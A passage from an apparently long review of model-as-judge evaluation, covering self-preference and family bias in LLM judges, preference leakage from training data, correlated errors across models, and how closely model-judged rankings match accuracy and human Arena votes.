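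Self-preference does not vary consistently with answer length. On LiveCodeBench, it was absent for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs (a ratio of 0.90) and strong for the longest quarter (5.32). In the medical study, models favoured their longer answers less than their shorter ones when replying to a single question, but more when holding a consultation.

A judge can also repeat a mistake it made when writing its own answer. If GPT-5 misread a programming problem when it wrote the code, it may misread the problem again when judging the code and accept the program as correct. Another model's program may fail the same test because of a different bug that GPT-5 easily finds. GPT-5 would then pass its own incorrect programs more often, even without a bias towards its own work. The control with equally wrong answers doesn't rule this out, because two answers can be wrong for different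 reasons.

A closer test compares the judges' own wrong answers with substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer. If judges only repeated their wrong conclusions, they should have accepted these substitutes as readily as their own answers. Three of the larger models still favoured their own by 8 to 13 points. The wording or the reasoning must have made the difference, and the reasoning could still contain the repeated mistake.

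Asking the judge to reason before its verdict should help if the problem is carelessness, but the evidence is mixed. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that long reasoning made judges vote less often for their own wrong answers. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no regular pattern. Reasoning raised the excess for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500 from −2.8 to 18.4 points and lowered it for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU from 10.3 to −4.8. When Pombal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude 4.5 Sonnet on IFEval from its default setting to "low", its accuracy as a judge rose from 84 to 92 percent, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56. The margins of error overlap, but a judge that repeats its own errors would produce this pattern, because more reasoning helps it find other models' mistakes while leading it back to the same wrong conclusion about its own answer.

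## Judges that favour models like themselves

A developer can prevent self-preference by barring each model from judging its own answers, but the judge may still favour other models that resemble it. These models may come from the same company, have learned from text the judge generated, or make the same mistakes for no obvious reason. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call a judge's tendency to favour similar models "affinity bias", a term from research on hiring, where interviewers prefer candidates with knowledge and traits like their own.

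### How alike are two models?

Counting how often two models agree is a poor measure of similarity, because accurate models agree mostly by being right. If two models each answer 90 percent of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If each is only 50 percent accurate, they will agree in this way on 50 percent.

An older measure, error consistency, subtracts this expected overlap:

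error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

Error consistency is 0 when two models overlap as much as their accuracies predict, and 1 when they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. But it treats two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident the models are. Goel and colleagues devised CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix both problems. CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to each option in multiple-choice questions.

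The first step is to find the observed agreement. For every question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products:

observed = average over questions of [sum over options of p₁(option) × p₂(option)]

This is how often the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The next step is to find the agreement expected by chance. With m₁ and m₂ as the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option,

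expected = m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

The first product covers cases where both are right. The rest covers cases where both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option, assuming that all wrong options are equally tempting. CAPA then has the same form as error consistency:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two fully confident models each get half of a set of ten-option questions right. Their expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/9, or about 28 percent. If they actually give the same answer to 46 percent of the questions, CAPA is 0.25.

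CAPA also accounts for how confident the models are. In an example from the paper, two models answer two questions with two options each. One gives its preferred options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives the same options 0.7 and 0.6. Both are right on the first question and wrong on the second, so their error consistency is 1. Their CAPA is only 0.21. Neither model is certain, so answers drawn at random from their probabilities would often differ.

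### Nine judges and 39 models

To test for affinity bias, Goel and colleagues took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, that make sense without answer options. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers.

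Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent.

Across all the models, a judge's marks correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. Much of this is expected because stronger models deserve better marks and also tend to be more similar to a strong judge. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which compare similarity with the part of the marks that accuracy doesn't explain. These ranged from 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with up to 27 billion parameters, and from 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. Similarity thus accounts for 12 to 42 percent of the remaining variation in marks. The evidence is weakest for Llama-3.3-70B, whose 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.60.

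The control for accuracy is imperfect because it uses multiple-choice results, whereas the judges marked free-text answers, and some models are better at one format than the other. When five judges who had the correct answers marked the free-text replies, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did unusually well compared with their multiple-choice scores. Some of the Qwen judge's apparent bias towards the small Qwen model may therefore reflect better free-text answers. Goel and colleagues also note that their result is a correlation. To show that similarity causes higher scores, researchers would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

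### From single marks to pairwise ratings

These judges marked one answer at a time, but their marks can be converted to Elo ratings by assuming that a judge would prefer an answer it considers right to one it considers wrong, and call every other pair a tie. A model's expected score is then 50 percent plus half the difference between the two models' marks. The small Qwen model would score 52 percent against the Llama model and lead by 14 Elo points based on the Qwen judge's marks, but would score 45 percent and trail by 35 points based on the two models' multiple-choice accuracy.

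But a real pairwise judge may behave differently. It sees both answers at once, so the better one may expose an error in the other. When both look right, it may decide by style instead of calling a tie.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four judges, one each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, compare pairs of answers from all four families to 194 prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts in total. No judge compared answers it had written itself.

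Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism by keeping the family being judged fixed and changing the judge. Subtracting the score that a judge gives other families from the score it gives its own mixes bias with quality. The table gives both estimates as differences in percentage points.

| Family judged | Score from its own family's judge | Score from the other three judges | Difference between judges | Naive estimate |
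|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The naive estimate makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look neutral, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's were the worst. When the answers were held fixed, the two judges favoured their own model families equally.

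The average difference was 6.7 points, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. This slightly overstates each judge's lean, because the other three favour their own families too. The judges gave their own families 55.1 percent on average, which would be exactly 50 without any family preference. A lean of 5.1 points would put one of two equally good models 36 Elo points ahead.

Human verdicts did not explain the same-family effect. On 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed, adding their verdict to the regression changed the effect from 0.370 to 0.382 log-odds. But the judges matched the human verdict only 57.1 percent of the time, and swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4 percent of pairs. The researchers counted those reversals as ties, which may have hidden some favouritism.

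Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. They gave tokens in that text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text. Controlling for this difference reduced the same-family effect from 0.299 to 0.116 log-odds. This doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, because text that is predictable to a judge may also resemble its own output in other ways.

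Family bias varies between model families. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In the medical study described in the previous section, Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. One of the two was the judge's own answer, so the researchers couldn't separate family bias from self-preference. But judges ranked their own answers only 1.22 places higher than other judges did. If they had favoured only their own answers, the average for the two would have been about 0.6 places. The higher observed average suggests that the related model benefited almost as much as the judge itself.

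### When the judge wrote the training data

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model or a relative of it later judges the student, it may reward habits that the student learned from the larger model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training data. They can be the same model, one can be derived from the other through further training or by learning from its answers, or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

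In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used versions without earlier instruction training so that the copies wouldn't already have another model's style. The three large models then judged the trained copies in pairs on two sets of prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

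For each student, the researchers averaged the win rates given by the two teachers in the comparison. They then calculated how far the win rate from the student's own teacher exceeded that average, as a percentage of the average. The "preference leakage score" is the mean of the two students' results. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60 percent against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives the same student 40 percent, the average is 50 percent and the score is 20 percent.

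With Mistral students, the score was 23.6 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 percent for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1 percent for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen students, the scores for the same pairs were 27.9, 21.9 and 1.7 percent. If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6 percent means each teacher rates its own student about 84 Elo points higher than the other, so the two teachers' estimates of the gap between the students differ by 167 points.

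The score can't show which teacher is biased, though. The two students' win rates add up to 100 percent, so bias in either teacher changes both halves of the calculation. Gemini might be the only judge that favours its own student, or GPT-4o and Llama might share a preference that Gemini lacks. A score near zero doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair either, because they might favour each other's students as much as their own.

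The next experiment varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using GPT and Gemini teachers with Mistral students. In the inheritance test, a student trained on a teacher's answers wrote the training data for a new student, and the original teacher judged the new student.

| Judge's relation to the author of the training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
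|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong after a second generation. It was much weaker when the judge was only related to the model that generated the data. The lowest figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are also weaker judges, so noisier judgments may explain part of the drop.

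Leakage rose with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold. Training the student on the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers, instead of on the teacher's own answers, reduced the leakage score from 23.6 to 5.2 percent. Showing the student a few of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without any training, produced no leakage.

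The teachers could not reliably recognise their students' writing. When they saw one answer at a time, they identified it correctly in 41 to 53 percent of cases. A small text classifier told the three students apart with 82.4 percent accuracy, so the students' writing did contain traces of their teachers. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning. This reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing only the formatting reduced it to 9.8 percent.

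A teacher model might also prefer its student's answers because they are better, and the teacher recognises good answers more reliably than other judges do. Li and colleagues checked this against human verdicts on pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's output, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of choosing the student's answer when people preferred the other was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of rejecting the student's answer when people preferred it. Random mistakes would affect both rates equally, so poor judgement alone doesn't explain the gap.

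### Do similar models agree because they are right?

Two good models should often agree, and a good judge should favour a model that shares its correct answers. The studies above address this by controlling for accuracy, holding the answers fixed while changing the judge, or comparing the judge's verdicts with people's. Another approach is to look only at questions that both models get wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using more than 350 models. On 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33 percent. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, two models that were both wrong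 agreed 42.3 percent of the time, against 12.7 percent by chance.

On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. In one case on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

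Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Weaker models scored too high, especially those from the same company, because errors they shared with the key counted as correct. Stronger models scored too low. If a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and the key is 70 percent accurate, the two can agree on at most 80 percent of questions. The experiment isolates the effect of shared errors, but a real judge can do better than a fixed key by reading a model's reasoning and revising its own answer.

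Random guessing is also too low a baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed such data with a model from educational testing, which in this case gives each answer option its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

Two models can also have a higher CAPA because they find the same questions hard. Suppose each gets 90 percent of the easy questions right and 10 percent of the hard ones. The test has equal numbers of both, with ten options per question. Even if the models' errors are otherwise unrelated, they give the same answer to about 46 percent of questions, for a CAPA of 0.25, as in the earlier example.

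A second experiment by Jo and colleagues complicates this explanation. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models appeared to have no excess correlation, but it emerged as they added models from other companies. If similar models all get a question wrong because they share a weakness, the question just looks difficult when no other models are included. The researchers conclude that the data can't show whether the Helm models are independent or so alike that their similarity is hidden.

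Measuring difficulty with human labels avoids this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used 100 labels per item and sorted the items by how much people disagreed. With fine-grained categories, difficulty explained 13 to 34 percent of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges. The rest may reflect shared blind spots, although items that people find clear can still be hard for models.

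A judge's error distorts a rating only when one contestant shares it and the other doesn't. High correlation across the whole pool therefore doesn't by itself prove that a ranking is biased. How much more closely the judge resembles some contestants than others is the more relevant measure.

### Are newer models still converging?

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. CAPA, their measure of this similarity, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and more strongly among instruction-tuned models. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty was not the main cause.

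Studies from 2026 show that newer models still share errors, but they compare models at a single point in time and don't track the trend. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions that a program could mark. The correlation between two models' errors on MMLU-Pro averaged 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families, compared with 0.53 and 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests. In a larger pool of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 percent, more than the 2.3 percent expected from the correlations between pairs.

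Different judges also tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did so almost as often. Many of these errors are debatable, however. Among items that several people had rated, Jev made 72 confident errors, 62 of them on items where the raters disagreed.

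Models that write alike may also share errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' responses compress together, which depends on how much structure the texts share. They used 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and corrected for length and character frequency. Models whose texts shared less structure also gave fewer of the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, after controls for ability and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation between structural difference and shared errors was modest, at −0.22. This suggests that a model which writes like the judge may also make the same mistakes, so it is hard to tell which similarity led the judge to prefer it.

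Choosing a judge from another family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models assess the same factual claims. The chance that both accept a false claim depends on their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

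With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent within them. With another method, it was higher across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent. The formula shows why the benefit is small. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers their joint errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Reducing each model's error rate to 15 percent instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, lowers them to 6.8 percent.

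## How far model-judged rankings match correct answers and human votes

A judge can put most models in the right order even if it shares errors with some of them and favours models related to it. Researchers can check this when they have correct answers or a large set of human votes. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) took questions with known answers, hid the answers from the judge, and compared its Elo-style ranking of the models with their ranking by accuracy.

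### Five exams without an answer key

The five benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that many models get wrong). The researchers removed any multiple-choice options, so the models had to answer in their own words. The judge then compared two answers and chose the one it was more confident was correct; ties were not allowed. A Bradley–Terry fit turned these choices into ratings.

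The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The table shows how often it ranked two models in the opposite order from their accuracies.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Comparisons | Model pairs out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 492 | 12 | 30,000 | 4 of 66 (6%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 126 | 10 | 5,000 | 4 of 45 (9%) |
| GSM8K | 1,318 | 27 | 100,000 | 26 of 351 (7%) |
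| BIG-Bench Hard | 4,583 | 13 | 115,000 | 6 of 78 (8%) |
| SimpleQA | 500 | 11 | 10,000 | 11 of 55 (20%) |

A random ranking would get about half the pairs wrong. On the first four benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was above 0.9. The ratings rose roughly in line with accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.88 over all five benchmarks. On GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, the judge compared only 20 to 30 percent of the possible pairs of answers, so a good ranking doesn't require every comparison.

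Remeli and Hardt made the ranking task somewhat easier by keeping only models whose accuracies differed by at least one percentage point, which removed 22 percent of the models on average. When they relaxed this rule on GSM8K, where it had removed the most models, the pool grew from 27 models to 41, and Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

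They also compared ways of turning verdicts into a ranking. Averaged over the benchmarks, tau was 0.79 for the Bradley–Terry fit, 0.77 for plain win rates and 0.72 for sequential Elo. This supports using a joint fit when the models don't change.

Asking the judge to mark each answer separately as right or wrong worked about as well as pairwise comparison when the judge was strong. With the larger gpt-oss-120b, both methods had an average tau of 0.83. With o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, direct marking scored 0.85 and pairwise comparison 0.82. The methods differed most when the judge was weak.

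### Judges that don't know the answers

On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9 percent of the questions correctly and came last among the models tested. Yet when it judged answers in pairs, it put just 20 percent of the model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38.2 percent when it marked answers one at a time.

A judge doesn't need to know many answers to rank models, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose model A answers a share a of the questions correctly and model B a share b. When exactly one answer is right, the judge picks it with probability q. When both are right or both are wrong, it flips a coin. The share of questions that only A gets right exceeds the share that only B gets right by a − b, so

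A's expected score = 1/2 + (q − 1/2) × (a − b)

If q, the probability that the judge picks the correct answer when only one of the two is correct, is above one half, the more accurate model ranks higher given enough comparisons. Suppose model A is right 70 percent of the time and model B 50 percent. A perfect judge gives A a score of 60 percent, a lead of 70 Elo points, and a judge with q = 0.7 gives A 54 percent, a lead of 28 points. Both judges rank A first, but distinguishing A's score from a tie takes about 600 comparisons with the weaker judge and about 100 with the perfect one.

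The formula depends only on the difference between the two accuracies, so the ranking still doesn't show how high either one is, as Remeli and Hardt acknowledge.

However, the calculation doesn't explain why pairwise comparison should beat direct marking. A judge that marks single answers would also rank the models correctly if it were equally strict with all of them. But a judge can be stricter with some kinds of answer than with others, and the results for two of the other judges show how much this matters. The table gives Kendall's tau on SimpleQA.

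| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Pairwise comparison | Direct marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |

Pairwise comparison did better for three of the four weak judges, which the researchers take as evidence that it is more robust. But the ranking from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had a tau of 0.16, meaning that 42 percent of the pairs were in the wrong order, little better than chance. Google's Gemma 3 got 38 percent wrong. The success with weak judges therefore comes mainly from two related OpenAI models and doesn't show that every weak judge would work.

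Phi-4's direct marks ranked the models poorly because it marked 77 percent of refusals as incorrect, while SimpleQA's accuracy score counts only attempted answers. Models that often declined to answer when unsure, especially Claude models, therefore fell to the bottom of Phi-4's ranking. The pairwise test left refusals out, so part of its advantage may come from an easier set of answers. Gemma 3 marked 91 percent of all attempted answers as correct, but its direct marks still ranked the models well because the few answers it rejected came mostly from the least accurate models.

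### How a bias can change the ratings but not the order

Suppose four models have true ratings of 1300, 1200, 1100 and 1000, and the second and fourth belong to the judge's family. If the judge's affinity bias adds 36 points to their ratings, the size estimated in the previous section for one group of judges, the ratings become 1300, 1236, 1100 and 1036. The gap between the first and second models and the gap between the third and fourth both shrink from 100 points to 64, and the gap between the second and third grows to 136, but the order of the models is still correct.

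A bias reverses the order of two models only if it favours the weaker one by more than the true gap between them, so a small bias is enough among closely matched leaders. On 22 November 2026, Claude models were fifth to tenth in Arena's text ranking, with ratings from 1,507 to 1,501, and the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527. Arena's ratings come from human votes. A model judge that produced the same ratings but added 36 points to each Claude model would have put all six above Gemini.

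Remeli and Hardt tested the effect of bias by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry fit. Four terms described the answer's style (its length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages), and another indicated whether the answer came from the judge's own model family. With gpt-oss-20b as judge, the corrections improved the ranking slightly on MMLU-Pro and hardly changed it elsewhere. Results were similar with other judges.

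Part of the explanation is that most of the models were far apart in accuracy, so a moderate bias couldn't reverse their order. The family correction could also affect few models, because OpenAI had made only three of the 24 from which the researchers drew the contestants for four of the benchmarks. As explained earlier, one judge's verdicts aren't enough to determine the size of such a bias. But the main result doesn't depend on the corrections, because the uncorrected order was already close to the order by accuracy and left little to improve.

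### Clues in pairs with no right choice

In almost 58 percent of the comparisons, both answers were correct or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the verdict. When Remeli and Hardt fitted the ratings to these pairs alone, Kendall's tau was still 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs, which means the judge was responding to something else that more accurate models did better.

The researchers traced part of this result to what they call echo, in which some models fail to stop after their final answer and repeat it, or invent further questions and answer those too. On BIG-Bench Hard, a model labelled 65 percent of the answers as containing echo. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and 97.8 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Less accurate models echoed more, and judges favoured answers without it.

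To test whether echo itself changed the verdicts, the researchers took 500 pairs of BIG-Bench Hard answers that contained no echo and added it to one answer at a time by pasting in the question and answer three more times. The judge, o3, originally preferred answer A in 65 percent of pairs. It preferred A in 29 percent when the echo was in A and 81 percent when it was in B, a difference of 52 percentage points.

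When exactly one of the answers was correct, the difference was only 7 points, and its confidence interval included zero. The researchers conclude that the judge relies on correctness when it can and otherwise on echo. This is plausible, but the second test had only 108 pairs, and its interval allows for an effect of up to 21 points.

Echo makes the ranking look better, but this effect may not last. A developer could remove the clue by cutting off everything after the final answer, which would not make the model more accurate. Models that never echo would not give the judge this clue either. Remeli and Hardt did not test models that developers had optimised to win comparisons, so their results apply only to models without that optimisation.

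### The right order on a stretched scale

Most prompts on a chat site have no answer key, so researchers compare model judges with human voters. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) had eight open models each judge about 25,000 Arena comparisons, drawn from votes on 55 models. The judges saw each pair in both orders and scored both answers on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity. The answer with the higher average score won, but if the winner changed between the two orders, the comparison counted as a tie.

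The Spearman correlation between the judges' rankings and the human ranking ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, but the judges' ratings were off by 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the largest rating error despite a rank correlation of 0.94, so a judge's ranking can be close to the human one even when its ratings are inaccurate.

On average, the judges rated the weakest quarter of the models 61 points too low and the strongest quarter 40 points too high, which widened the gap between them by about 100 points. Kargi and Salinas attribute this to the fit counting narrow wins the same as large ones, so that scores of 9 and 8 have the same effect as scores of 8 and 2. A judge may score the stronger model slightly higher on prompt after prompt, while human voters split or call a tie. People called about 40 percent of the comparisons ties, and ties bring ratings closer together.

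A simple test supports the idea that most of the error comes from score differences being too large by the same factor. When the researchers counted every win as three quarters of a win and one quarter of a loss, the average error fell from 45.8 to 17.5 points, though they chose that fraction in hindsight. Their main method, which uses human votes on other models to convert score differences into probabilities, reduced the error to 17.9 points and left the order almost unchanged.

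A small test on a different task shows the same pattern. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a model judge and one human rater scored 20 pairs of program texts, each pairing the raw output of a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs source code from a finished program, with a cleaned-up version. Their scores for overall usefulness had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the gap between raw and cleaned text was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. With only one human rater, either estimate of the gap could be wrong.

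### Why poor verdicts can produce a good ranking

On single comparisons, the eight judges agreed with the human voters only 44 to 49 percent of the time, counting ties as a separate verdict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.23. When both the voter and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 72 to 78 percent of the time.

Brocai and Becker (2026) explain in *Pair Difficulty Matters* how model judges can rank models well despite some wrong verdicts. Most disagreements, reversals and cycles occur between models of nearly equal strength, where a wrong verdict can at worst swap neighbours in the ranking. The overall ranking depends mostly on pairs that are far apart in strength, and judges seldom get those wrong. In a simulation and two collections of human ratings, common tests of a judge, such as how often it contradicts itself,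 were only weakly related to the accuracy of its ranking.

This doesn't help with a ranking of near equals, because there every pair is a hard one.

How well model-judged rankings match human votes also depends on the prompts and the judge. When Kargi and Salinas repeated the test on votes from ComparIA, a French-language site, the rank correlations fell to between 0.72 and 0.85, and the average errors rose to between 62 and 161 points. They also cite the Arena-Hard leaderboard, where Gemini 2.5 wins 79.0 percent of comparisons against the baseline and ranks second with one judge, but wins 49.1 percent and ranks eighth with another.

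*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested whether model judges rank systems as people do, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Five model judges each compared answers from nine systems in about 4,000 comparisons that people had also judged. The researchers had set a median Kendall's tau of 0.8 as the standard for agreement with the human ranking, but the judges' median was 0.667. Two judges ordered two of the 36 pairs of systems differently from people, two ordered six pairs differently, and one ordered 15 differently. Two cheap models, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with people more closely than Anthropic's larger, more expensive models did.

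Random mistakes could explain the errors in the rankings. For each judge, the researchers simulated random mistakes at the rate it had disagreed with people, and the simulated rankings were often as bad as the real one. With nine systems, a difference of a few pairs between judges may also be due to chance.

### How far the human rating may lie from the judged one

The margins of error described earlier leave out a judge's systematic errors, such as a stretched scale. Kargi and Salinas therefore calculate a conformal interval, which uses the judge's past errors to estimate how far a new model's human rating may be from its model-judged rating.

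They start with models that have both kinds of rating and divide each one's error by the standard error of its model-judged rating. Then they find a value, k, that about 90 percent of these ratios don't exceed. For a new model,

interval = model-judged rating ± k × standard error

If the new model is similar to the earlier ones, the interval should contain its human rating at least 90 percent of the time. The method needs no assumption about why the judge errs.

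With plain wins and losses, the intervals were typically 132 to 261 points wide, depending on the judge. The correction from human votes narrowed them to between 74 and 143 points. Even a width of 74 points means a margin of 37 on either side, which is larger than the gap between first and tenth place on Arena in November 2026.

Whether new models resemble old ones also matters. When Kargi and Salinas applied the value of k from their main data set to a newer collection of Arena votes, the intervals that should have covered 90 percent of the human ratings covered only 71 percent. Recalculating k with human ratings from the new collection raised coverage to 94 percent.

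### A judge's consistency and its own rating

Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, turned the question around and asked whether a model's behaviour as a judge predicts the rating that people give its answers. They had 24 models compare existing answers from 140 pairs of other models, with 20 prompts for each pair. If a judge prefers one model of a pair in a share p of the comparisons, counting ties as half, its consistency is

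consistency = 1 − 4 × average of p × (1 − p)

A judge scores 1 if it always prefers the same model of a pair and 0 if it splits its verdicts evenly. This score had a correlation of 0.91 with the judge's own Elo rating from human votes. A straight line fitted to the data predicted the ratings with an average error of 35.2 points. The ratings were spread fairly evenly from 1008 to 1315, so guessing the midpoint every time would have given an average error of about 77 points.

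Most of the information came from pairs of models with large rating gaps, and the ten pairs with the largest gaps were enough for a correlation of 0.88. Strong judges reliably preferred the better model in those pairs, and weak judges did not. Even a perfect judge would look inconsistent when comparing two models of similar strength, since a true win rate of 60 percent gives a consistency of only 0.04.

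Consistency, like an absence of cycles, doesn't show that the judge prefers the right answers. The measure worked on these 24 models because the stronger ones also happened to be more consistent judges, and the researchers needed human votes to find that out. The correlation was only 0.12 among the strongest group, so consistency can separate weak models from strong ones but can't rank the strongest.

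### A 54-point error among the leaders

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that estimates a model's Arena rating from model-judged comparisons. In a test on 20 models and 2,000 comparisons, with Google's open Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the estimated ratings differed from those based on human votes by 54 Elo points on average.

This is three times the 17.9 points in the larger study, although both methods account for the size of the score difference. One reason is the small sample of 100 to 200 comparisons per model, which by itself gives a rating a standard error of about 25 to 35 points. The software also used a fixed conversion from scores to probabilities, whereas the larger study fitted a separate one for each judge using human votes.

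The models were also closer in strength than in many earlier tests. In a separate check on 20 models, Gemma's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the human ranking (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.91). Its kappa on single comparisons was 0.17. But when the researchers judged 200 comparisons themselves, they reached a kappa of only 0.2, so much of the disagreement must come from differences in taste rather than a fault in Gemma.

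An error of 54 points can make two equal models appear to split 58–42. Whether an error of that size reverses the order of two unequal models depends on the true gap between them. The table shows how often a model-judged ranking would put the better of two models first, assuming errors are normally distributed and independent across models.

| True gap | Average error of 54 points | Average error of 17.9 points |
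|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 53% | 59% |
| 26 points | 61% | 79% |
| 100 points | 85% | 99.9% |
| 200 points | 98% | almost 100% |

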